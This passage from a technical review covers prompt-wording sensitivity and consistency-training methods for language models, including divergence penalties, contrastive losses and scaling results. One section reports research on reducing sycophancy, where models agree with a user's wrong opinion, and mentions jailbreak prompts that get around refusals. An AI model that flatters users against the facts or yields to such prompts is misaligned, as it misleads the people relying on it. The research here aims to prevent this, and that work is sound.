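
Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", and a model gives it a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another. The ordinary training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, here 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.671 under both wordings would have the same average loss. Ordinary training on paraphrases therefore favours neither model, but a consistency loss favours the second because its prediction does not change with the wording.

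Both losses are lowest for a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 under every wording, so the added penalty only matters while the model falls short of that. A developer can also compute the penalty without knowing the correct answer, so it can be used to train on unlabelled examples.

### Measuring disagreement

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

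KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)],

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.368 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) is 0.511. This asymmetry is acceptable when one instruction serves as the reference for the others. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence treats both sides equally by comparing each with their average, M:

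JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M | Average of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| KL(P‖M) | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) | 0.116 |
| KL(Q‖M) | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) | 0.087 |
| JS(P, Q) | Average of 0.116 and 0.087 | 0.102 |

The JS divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.693. It can be zero even when the model prefers the same wrong answer under both wordings, so most methods add it to the ordinary loss rather than using it alone.

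The divergence is also a poor indicator of whether the model's answer changes. Moving from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) reverses the preferred answer but gives a divergence of only 0.0002. Moving from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.70, 0.30) keeps the same answer but gives a divergence of 0.098. Training can therefore reduce the divergence considerably without making the answers much more consistent.

### Soft prompts with a divergence penalty

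Sun and colleagues tried to close the gap they had found between seen and unseen instructions. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions for 986 examples from the Flan collection and 1,000 tasks from Alpaca's data. Each training batch contained the same example with its original instruction and with paraphrases of it. They added a loss term, weighted at 0.8, that measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities for the original and for each paraphrase.

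They froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a few vectors placed in front of the input. For comparison, they trained all of the model's parameters and ran both versions without the divergence term. The table gives accuracy on the students' unseen instructions.

| Additional training | Flan-T5, MMLU | Flan-T5, BIG-bench | Alpaca, MMLU | Alpaca, BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 51.9 | 39.7 | 42.9 |
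| All parameters, paraphrases only | 40.1 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| All parameters, with divergence term | 43.6 | 43.1 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt, paraphrases only | 47.6 | 52.1 | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with divergence term | 47.9 | 53.7 | 41.8 | 46.6 |

The full method raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.7 points. Nearly all of this came from the divergence term, since a soft prompt trained on the paraphrases alone added at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on seen instructions hardly changed, so the gap between seen and unseen instructions narrowed, from 4.7 points to 1.3 in the case of Alpaca on BIG-bench. This is unusually direct evidence that a consistency loss can reduce template overfitting, because people wrote the test wordings, rather than the model that wrote the training paraphrases.

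Training all the parameters on the paraphrases lowered every score, on both seen and unseen instructions. The cause may be the learning rate rather than the paraphrases. Sun and colleagues report a single rate, 0.0005, which is at least five times as high as any that Sadrieh and Štefánik later chose for their models. Such a high rate may suit training a few new vectors but damage a model that already works.

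The gains for Flan-T5 were also uneven. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on yes-or-no tasks and by less than half a point in each of the other categories. Sun and colleagues wanted to reduce the average distance between the representations of seen and unseen instructions. This distance fell most on yes-or-no tasks, from 30.1 to 27.9, but rose slightly on question answering, from 22.4 to 23.0, even though accuracy improved there too.

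### Consistency with and without labels

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar method, PPCL, for voice assistants. Given the request "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to identify the intent (setting an alarm) and label the details, or slots (a time and a date). Qiang and colleagues replaced words in the request with synonyms or similar-sounding words, or paraphrased the whole sentence. They changed only the user's request and kept the instruction to the model the same.

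PPCL trains on pairs of original and altered requests with three losses:

L = λ₁L_original + λ₂L_altered + λ₃L_JS.

The first two terms are the ordinary loss on each version, and L_JS is the JS divergence between the model's output probabilities for the two versions. When both outputs have the same length, the method compares them token by token. Paraphrases can change the length, so for these it compares the probabilities averaged over all output tokens. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so two outputs with the same labels in different places could look identical.

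The altered requests lowered the performance of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The table shows how much of that drop each method recovered on MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to assistants. The last two columns average the results for synonyms, similar-sounding words and paraphrases.

| Losses used | Altered examples added | Paraphrases: intent | Paraphrases: slots | All changes: intent | All changes: slots |
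|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original + JS | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Original + altered | 3,000–6,000 | 31% | 45% | 46% | 49% |
| Original + altered | 50,000 | 57% | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| All three (PPCL) | 3,000–6,000 | 57% | 60% | 59% | 69% |

With the same number of examples, adding the JS term to the two ordinary losses improved recovery in every case. On paraphrases, however, plain training on about eight times as many altered examples did as well on intents and better on slots. PPCL's main advantage there is that it needs less data, which matters less now that a language model can easily produce paraphrases. Qiang and colleagues tuned the three loss weights separately for each dataset.

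The JS term did little unless the altered examples also had labels. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the divergence term produced most of the gain. Their models had already undergone broad instruction tuning, so training on a few more labelled examples may have added little.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, proposed swarm distillation, which presents unlabelled examples under several prompts and trains the model to make its predictions agree. It raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0 model on RTE by about 10 points. The method worked about as well when they tuned the model at test time on much less data. They also tried unlabelled examples from other datasets, so that a developer would not need examples of the test task. Without labels, the training cannot correct a mistake that the model makes under most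 prompts, so the method depends on the model already being right more often than wrong.

### Aligning internal representations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, proposed CoIN, which compares the model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities. For each training example, it uses three kinds of item:

| Item | Instruction | Input and answer |
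|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Original | Original |
| Positive | Reworded | Same as the anchor |
| Negative | Original | A different input with a different answer |

The loss is small when the anchor's representation is closer to the positive than to the negatives:

L_contrast = −ln [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))].

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, and each s⁻ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and a negative. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss, and Yan and colleagues set it to 0.05. With one negative, s⁺ = 0.9 and s⁻ = 0.8, the loss is 0.127. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss rises to 0.693.

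The choice of negatives matters because models already separate different tasks well. When Yan and colleagues used items from other tasks as negatives, the loss soon became small and robustness improved only a little. Negatives with the same instruction are harder because the model must distinguish them by content.

The training set contained 52,000 examples from 25 FLAN datasets, each with two instructions. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on it with CoIN and, for comparison, with only the ordinary loss. They tested the models on ten GLUE datasets with six new instructions each. They also altered the instructions with misspellings, word replacements, random strings of characters or paraphrasing. The table gives average accuracy.

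| Test instructions | Alpaca | Ordinary tuning | CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Misspelled | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Words replaced | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Random string added | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrased | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

Yan and colleagues report that CoIN gains an average of 2.5 points over ordinary tuning, though the differences in their table average 2.9. The gain was smallest for paraphrases, at 1.5 points. Most of the reduction in variability came from ordinary tuning. For paraphrased instructions, the standard deviation fell from 16.9 points to 11.8 with ordinary tuning and to 10.6 with CoIN.

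The benefit was largest for judging grammar, where the standard deviation fell from 9.2 to 3.9, and for judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, where it fell from 11.0 to 5.9. On natural language inference, it fell only from 3.7 to 3.5. CoIN behaved like ordinary tuning when the weight of the contrastive loss was low, and performance dropped sharply when the weight was too high.

All the GLUE tasks had appeared in training, and only the instructions were new. Yan and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of a new task. The results therefore do not show whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar tasks.

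### A comparison on unfamiliar tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik tested both methods on unfamiliar tasks, using the same 48 training datasets, 11 held-out datasets and four models as in their comparison of batch schedules. Since PPCL and CoIN require all wordings of an example to share one answer, the closest plain baseline is shuffled training on templates with the same expected answers. The table gives Rouge-L scores on the held-out tasks.

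| Model | Plain: mean | Plain: worst template | PPCL: mean | PPCL: worst template | CoIN: mean | CoIN: worst template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.531 | 0.316 | 0.511 | 0.302 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.634 | 0.473 | 0.649 | 0.470 | 0.643 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.549 | 0.416 | 0.521 | 0.368 | 0.529 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.663 | 0.477 | 0.659 | 0.480 | 0.673 | 0.480 |

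Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that the added losses are hard to justify, because plain multi-template training mostly matched or beat them. The main exception was CoIN on the larger Qwen model, where it had the highest mean of any method. They compare each loss with the best of several plain schedules, which is a demanding standard. Against the single plain schedule in the table, CoIN had a higher mean on both large models and a lower one on both small models. None of the differences in means exceeds 0.028, and repeated training runs might vary that much by chance.

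PPCL puts all the templates of an example in the same batch. Sadrieh's thesis includes a run that keeps this batching but drops the JS term, which makes it possible to isolate the term's effect.

| Model | Mean without JS term | Mean with JS term | Worst template without | Worst template with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.504 | 0.521 | 0.289 | 0.371 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.640 | 0.655 | 0.508 | 0.563 |
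| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.547 | 0.511 | 0.434 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.394 | 0.396 |

The scores rose on three models and fell on the small Qwen model. Sadrieh trained that model with a third of the learning rate used for ordinary training, which may have contributed to the drop. Even where the JS term helped, it was making up for a weak batch arrangement. Plain shuffled training had a higher mean than PPCL on all four models, though by only 0.001 on the smallest Llama model.

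In the thesis, PPCL did best on the larger Llama model, where it had the highest worst-template score and the lowest local variance of any method. It also had the highest mean under forced choice, 0.587 compared with 0.564 for shuffled training. In the later paper, however, its worst-template Rouge-L score on the same model was 0.470, lower than the 0.519 from training on a single template.

These experiments test only one consistency loss and one contrastive loss, on models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly short answers from a fixed set. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned PPCL's loss weight on the two small models. On the small Qwen model, the mean stayed between 0.495 and 0.509 for weights from 0.1 to 10, so a better weight would probably not change the result much. The two authors took CoIN's weight and temperature from Yan and colleagues without tuning them. CoIN had been sensitive to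 its weight on Alpaca, so tuning might have improved its results here.

### Why the benefit does not carry over

To find out why the losses helped so little, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured what each one penalises. The next table gives the average JS divergence between templates at the first answer token.

| Model | Trained tasks: one template | Trained tasks: several, shuffled | Trained tasks: PPCL | Held-out tasks: one template | Held-out tasks: several, shuffled | Held-out tasks: PPCL |
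|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.109 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

Plain training on several templates had already removed 60% to 78% of the divergence on trained tasks. This left little for PPCL to improve, though it lowered divergence further on both Llama models. On held-out tasks, this advantage disappeared for the smaller Llama model and nearly disappeared for the larger one. The reduction from plain multi-template training also shrank on held-out tasks, to about a fifth on the two large models and to nothing on the small ones. Agreement learned on one set of tasks seems to transfer poorly to others with either method.

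Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar an example's representation was to that of the same example under another template than to those of other examples. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, this difference on held-out tasks was between 0.74 and 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer, CoIN's advantage over the other methods was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models. On the Llama models, CoIN did worse than the best plain schedule.

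CoIN's design may explain this. By the last answer token, the correct answer is already in the model's input. The positive always has the same answer as the anchor, and the negatives have different ones. The model can therefore reduce much of the loss by representing that answer, without learning that two instructions mean the same thing.

Sadrieh tried to fix this by applying the loss at the last token of the prompt, where a larger difference had tended to go with higher scores across training methods. As intended, the difference at that position rose on the two small models, from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61. But the mean Rouge-L score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 points on Qwen, and local variance did not improve. Separating the representations at that position was therefore not enough to make the model more robust, at least with the original weight and temperature.

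These results are compatible with the original findings for PPCL and CoIN, both of which came from tasks the models were trained on. They are harder to reconcile with the findings of Sun and colleagues, whose soft prompts helped on new benchmarks. Sun and colleagues started from models that were already instruction-tuned and left their parameters unchanged, while Sadrieh and Štefánik trained base models. Testing soft prompts with the same data and models would show whether that difference matters.

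### Conflicting updates from different templates

The batch experiments raised the possibility that templates interfere with one another during training. For each batch, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each parameter. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the gradients that different templates produced for the same examples on the two Llama models.

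The gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. But for 57% of the smaller model's trainable parameters and 64% of the larger model's, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which are closest to the prompt. In the larger model, it was about 23 percentage points lower in the last layer than in the first.

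The high proportion of conflicting parameters is roughly what a cosine similarity of 0.54 implies. If the gradients for each parameter were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, at least two of four templates would have gradients with opposite signs on 60% of parameters, and at least two of five on 67%. Gradients from different examples under one template also conflict, so measuring that conflict would show how much of the conflict between templates is specific to wording.

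Sadrieh developed two methods to reduce the interference, based on techniques for merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient for each template.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of values to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and take the sign of the total.
4. Average only the values with that sign.

Suppose four templates give a parameter the values 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0 after the second step. Their ordinary average is 0.2. Because their total is positive, Prompt-TIES ignores the last two values and averages the others to get 0.5. Prompt-DARE differs only in the second step, where it sets a random 20% of values to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both methods need to hold several gradients in memory at once.

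The table compares them with shuffled training on held-out tasks, using local variance on solvable examples.

| Model | Shuffled: mean | Shuffled: local variance | Prompt-TIES: mean | Prompt-TIES: local variance | Prompt-DARE: mean | Prompt-DARE: local variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.522 | 0.114 | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.481 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.548 | 0.124 | 0.541 | 0.056 | 0.540 | 0.056 |
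| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.658 | 0.031 | 0.643 | 0.026 | 0.637 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.599 | 0.033 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.546 | 0.033 |

On the two small models, both methods roughly halved local variance. The mean score fell by less than one point on Qwen but by two to four points on Llama. The gap between the best and worst templates narrowed much less, from 0.196 to 0.183 for Prompt-TIES on the small Qwen model. Sadrieh suggests that the methods reduce the interaction between templates and individual examples but do little for templates that work badly on nearly every example.

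This improvement largely disappears when forced choice replaces Rouge-L. Under forced choice, Prompt-TIES lowered local variance by 8% on the small Llama model and 2% on the small Qwen model, while Prompt-DARE lowered it by about 1% on both. The merging methods may have changed how the models write their answers more than which answers they favour.

Sadrieh picked six COPA examples because the small Llama model answered them inconsistently. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, though that answer was sometimes wrong. Almost any other model would probably have looked more consistent on examples chosen this way.

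On the two larger models, the merging methods had little or no advantage. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which he used only for those models. LoRA represents each weight change as a product of small matrices, so merging those matrices entry by entry does not cleanly merge the changes. Model size could also be the cause, since the experiment did not vary the two separately. Sadrieh did not tune the learning rate or the 20% threshold for either method.

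### Consistency training against sycophancy

Developers can also use consistency training when a prompt contains something the model should ignore. One case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired ordinary multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user favours a wrong answer, then trained models to respond to the second version as they would to the first.

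They compared two ways of training a model to respond consistently whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the output. The model first answers the plain question, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer when the opinion is included. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations. It penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, but only over the final stretch of text that they share, because training on all positions had proved unstable.

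A preliminary test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model suggested that matching the activations could work. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when Irpan and colleagues replaced its activations on the biased prompt with those from the plain prompt, but only to 65% when they did so at a single layer.

In the main experiments, on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Neither lowered accuracy on MMLU questions without a suggested answer, and BCT raised it slightly on the two 27-billion-parameter models. The MMLU questions were not part of the training data, so the reduction in sycophancy carried over to new questions with the same kind of cue. Fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worse than BCT in nearly every comparison. BCT worked better than ACT against prompts designed to get around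 a model's refusals.

In this task, unlike in paraphrasing, the developer knows which prompt to trust. The plain question provides the target, and only the response to the biased version has to change. When two paraphrases are equally good, neither answer is a known target, and a loss that pulls them together may weaken the better one. BCT also needs no divergence term, since it is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers. It did at least as well as the method that matched internal activations, much as plain multi-template training was competitive with PPCL and CoIN.

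## Whether larger models and larger tuning sets remove the effect

Larger models usually respond more consistently when the wording changes, but in a direct comparison across model sizes, the performance gap between seen and unseen instructions did not shrink. Tuning on more tasks mainly raises the average score. Tuning sets with millions of templates now exist, but their effect on robustness to rewording is still unknown.

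### Seen and unseen instructions at different sizes

Sun and colleagues repeated their comparison on Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The gap between seen and unseen instructions did not seem to narrow with size. They left open whether models with 175 billion parameters or more would do better.

Between the two largest versions, the overall drop did fall from 3.1 to 2.2 points. Most of that came from yes-or-no tasks, while the drop on question answering grew slightly. The scores also varied about as much across unseen instructions in the larger model. Averaged over the four categories, the standard deviation was 5.1 points at 3 billion parameters and 5.2 at 11 billion. For Alpaca it was 4.7 points at 7 billion and 4.9 at 13 billion. (The results table prints 14.0 for the larger Alpaca, but the four figures behind it average 4.9.)

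A constant gap could still hide some benefit from size, because a small model that does little better than guessing has little accuracy to lose.

### The spread across wordings

Much of the other evidence on model size measures how much scores vary across equivalent prompts. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found that the larger chat models of the time were no more consistent across paraphrases than the smaller ones. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a set of realistic user requests, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with its own and estimated how likely the model was to win. The table gives these win rates in percent.

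| Model | Average | Worst phrasing | Best phrasing | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, 7 billion | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 | 68% |
| Llama-2-chat, 13 billion | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 | 68% |
| Llama-2-chat, 70 billion | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 | 53% |
| Gemma 1.1, 2 billion | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 | 77% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 | 61% |

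The best and worst phrasings are chosen separately for each query, which widens the gaps between their scores. For the largest Llama model, the gap was 45.5 points.

A win rate cannot fall below zero, so a weak model's win rate has less room to vary. The last column, calculated from the published figures, therefore gives the spread relative to the average. By this measure, the spread was smaller in the largest model of each family.

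The three Llama models also struggled with different phrasings. The same phrasing was the worst for all three on only 2% of queries, and chance alone would produce about 1%. If the spread came from wordings that tuning had failed to cover, models from one family should mostly struggle with the same phrasings. Some of the spread may instead be random variation in the answers or the judging.

In Sadrieh's experiments, the effect of size depended on the model family. Averaged over his training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates fell from 0.287 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.217 for the 8-billion one. For Qwen, the gap was wider in the larger model. The next table gives the results for models trained on several templates in random order.

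| Measure | Llama, 1 to 8 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best-to-worst gap, free generation | 0.31 to 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Best-to-worst gap, forced choice | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.07 |
| Local variance, free generation | 0.114 to 0.031 | 0.124 to 0.033 |

Under forced choice, both trends reverse, so the gap widens with size for Llama and narrows for Qwen. A conclusion about size based on either gap alone would depend on the scoring rule. Local variance, by contrast, falls by about 73% in both families.

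The larger Qwen model's answers to individual examples varied less across templates than the small model's, even though the gap between its template averages was wider. This is possible because more of its remaining variation came from templates that did badly on nearly every example. Dataset averages hid 66% of the variation in the small model and 41% in the large one.

These models differed in more than size, since Sadrieh used LoRA only for the large ones and did not train the output layer of Qwen3-8B. Choi avoided that problem by measuring Qwen3 models before any training on the search task, and the larger models were again much steadier.

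Better models can also look steadier across wordings simply because high accuracy limits how much their results can vary. If a model gets a share *p* of right-or-wrong answers correct, averaged over all wordings, its local variance can be at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found a similar pattern across 12,000 instructions with eleven variants each, in which instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread and a straight line accounted for 70% of the variation. That study compared instructions rather than model sizes, but the same limit applies to a model that scores near the top of a benchmark, so a small spread there is weak evidence that wording no longer affects its answers.

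### A comparison of 50 open models

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that scores can miss. Their method measures how the words in a question combine to support the correct answer. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the same question many times, each time masking a different combination of its words.
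2. Record *v*, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the correct answer, for each version.
3. Calculate what each combination of words contributes beyond its parts. For two words, this is *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither).
4. Repeat the process with a second template and compare the two sets of contributions.

If the four values in step 3 are 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the pair of words contributes 1.2. Each sizeable contribution is scored by dividing the absolute difference between its two values by the average of their absolute values. The sensitivity score is the average of these scores. A contribution scores 0.67 if it doubles and 2, the maximum, if it changes sign.

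Within each series of models, the score fell as the number of parameters rose. Almost all instruction-tuned or chat versions also scored lower than their base models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models in the same family, even when both used similar numbers of parameters per token. Adding a single worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity in every model tested.

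The template substantially affected even the most stable model. Scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Even when two templates produced the same answer, most of the sizeable contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

Users see only the answers, so these internal changes matter less than one might conclude from the scores. The measure also weights modest and large contributions equally. It is still somewhat related to behaviour, because models with lower scores more often gave the same answer under different templates.

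The five templates in the main experiment differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Qin and colleagues then paraphrased and reordered instructions from Dolly-15k, a collection of varied requests, and reached the same conclusions about size and tuning. They did not compare familiar wordings with unfamiliar ones.

Qin and colleagues' result for instruction tuning conflicts with *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, which found that tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. The two studies used different measures. Qin and colleagues also tested developers' released chat models, which usually go through much more varied training than a single tuning set provides.

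### Recent models

A model's size still does not reliably predict how much its accuracy will vary with the prompt. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images in different prompt formats. The deviation in accuracy fell from 7.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 2.6 for the 32-billion version, but rose from 3.9 points for a smaller Gemma 3 model to 5.9 for the 27-billion one. The accuracy of several versions of GPT-5.2 also varied substantially with the format. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and may behave differently, and the test varied layout more than wording.

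*SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt, such as a user's stated opinion, changed a model's answers. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely. This suggests that training matters as well as size. NVIDIA, for example, reports that the effect of prompt wording in Nemotron 3 Nano fell by roughly half after it added varied prompts to the training data.

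In most tests, larger recent models are less sensitive to prompt wording and layout than small ones, but they are still affected. Outside researchers cannot see the tuning data of the strongest proprietary models, so it is unknown whether these models do better with wordings from that data.

### More tasks and datasets

Sanh and colleagues tested the effect of adding datasets while using all available prompts for each. They trained T0 on 39 datasets, T0+ on 49 and T0++ on 55.

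| Change in datasets | Median accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 39 to 49 | Higher on 5 of 5 held-out datasets | Narrower on 1 of 5 |
| 49 to 55 | Higher on 5 of 5 | Narrower on 2 of 5 |

Tuning on more datasets made the models more accurate but did not reliably narrow the spread between prompts, partly because some ANLI prompts do badly with every model. If the bad prompts stay near 34% while the good ones rise from 40% to 50%, the spread widens even though no prompt has become worse. Three of the five held-out datasets are rounds of ANLI, so this affects most of the comparison.

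Later collections added far more tasks. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, give these figures:

| Collection | Tasks | Examples | Form of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | 62 | 4.4 million | Short templates |
| P3, as used for T0 | 62 | 12 million | Short templates |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 | 5 million | Full task definitions |
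| OPT-IML | 1,545 | 17.9 million | Mixed |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million | Mixed |

The number of tasks grew about thirtyfold between the two versions of Flan, but more tasks do not necessarily mean more wordings for each task. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, gives each task a written definition instead of a set of interchangeable templates. The 2022 Flan collection also added prompts with written reasoning and prompts that reverse a task, which improved performance on held-out tasks. *OPT-IML* (2022) reports that tuning improved models with 30 and 175 billion parameters on four benchmarks with different styles of instruction. These gains do not show whether the models also became more consistent across different wordings of the same task.

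T0++ and the largest Flan-T5 are roughly comparable because both have 11 billion parameters and started from T5 models. Flan-T5 trained on many more tasks, yet it lost almost as much accuracy with unseen instructions as T0++ did, and more than T0++ if Winowhy is left out. This is weak evidence because the seen instructions for the two models were different, but it gives no sign that training on a broader range of tasks removes the loss.

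Liang and colleagues found that unfamiliar formats had a much larger effect. They tuned a T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions, using prompts that each contained a task definition followed by a worked example. They then tested it on prompts from four other collections, including Flan and PromptSource. With the prompts in their original formats, the model averaged 4.6% exact match. When GPT-3.5 rewrote them in the training format, the average rose to 36.3%. Training on a wide range of tasks in one format had not prepared the model for other formats.

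Familiarity probably explains only part of this difference. A simple rule that moved the available text into the right fields, with no rewording by GPT-3.5, already reached 34.3%. The converted prompts also included a worked example of a correct answer, which the original formats generally lacked. On two of the four collections, the model had scored no more than 0.2% with the original prompts, which suggests that its answers rarely had the expected form.

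### Varied tasks and uniform formats

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, studied instruction variety in a task simple enough to control completely. Each instruction is a rule that replaces the first occurrence of one string of letters with another. For example, "ana → ox" turns "banana" into "boxna". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples, varied the number of rules, and tested the models on new rules.

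With fewer than 300 rules, the models never learned to apply new ones, although they had seen each training rule more than 3,300 times. With 1,000 rules or more, they always learned to, even when each rule had only a handful of examples. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules.

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too similar. Models trained only on strings with a regular pattern, such as "aaabbbccc", could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less regular strings. Training on two kinds of pattern did not help, but training on three did.

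*Only-IF* (2024), by the same three researchers, extended this work to practical fine-tuning. With dataset size held constant, mixing in instructions from other fields improved both specialist models, such as those for writing code, and general ones. But in a simulated specialist task with algebra rules, performance peaked at an intermediate mix, because each example from outside the specialism replaced one from within it.

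This may seem to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that making instructions more uniform improved models. In one experiment, they combined 20 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with tasks from P3, either in their original formats or all in the same format. They tested the models on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks in that same format. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Tasks added from P3 | Original formats | One format |
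|---|---|---|
| The same 20 tasks | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| 20 different tasks | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Both sets | 29.1 | 31.0 |

A uniform format helped in every case, by 1.5 to 2.4 points. The gain was smaller for merged whole collections, where the average rose from 38.2 to 38.7. Combining the most tasks with a single format gave the highest score, but it beat the other uniform mixtures by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

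Both findings can hold because they concern different kinds of variety. Each rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiment specifies a different change to the text, so two rules are two tasks, not two wordings of one task. They also gave their models every rule and string in the same layout. Their experiment therefore combined varied tasks with uniform prompts, as did Liang and colleagues' best mixture.

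The value of a uniform format depends on who writes the prompts. Liang and colleagues tested the mixed and uniform tuning sets only on prompts in the uniform format, which favours a model trained entirely in it. A developer who controls every prompt can use that format too. Other users may not know the training format, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and the model that averaged 4.6% shows how badly a model can perform when the formats don't match. Training on several formats may slightly reduce accuracy on the standard one but protect against such mismatches.

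### Millions of templates

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) greatly increased the number of templates, to about 18 million. To make them, the researchers collected millions of queries that people had typed into search engines, forums and chatbots, and a small language model replaced the specific details with slots. The researchers then matched the templates to web documents, and another model filled the slots and took most of each answer directly from the document.

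Applying this method to one large set of documents produced about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, but even in a collection of 620 equally common templates, about the number in the original FLAN, each would account for only 0.16%. The rest of the distribution differs more. Each template occurs about 250 times on average, and a general one, such as a request for a summary, can apply to documents on many subjects. A particular wording is therefore a poorer clue to the subject than a template written for a single dataset.

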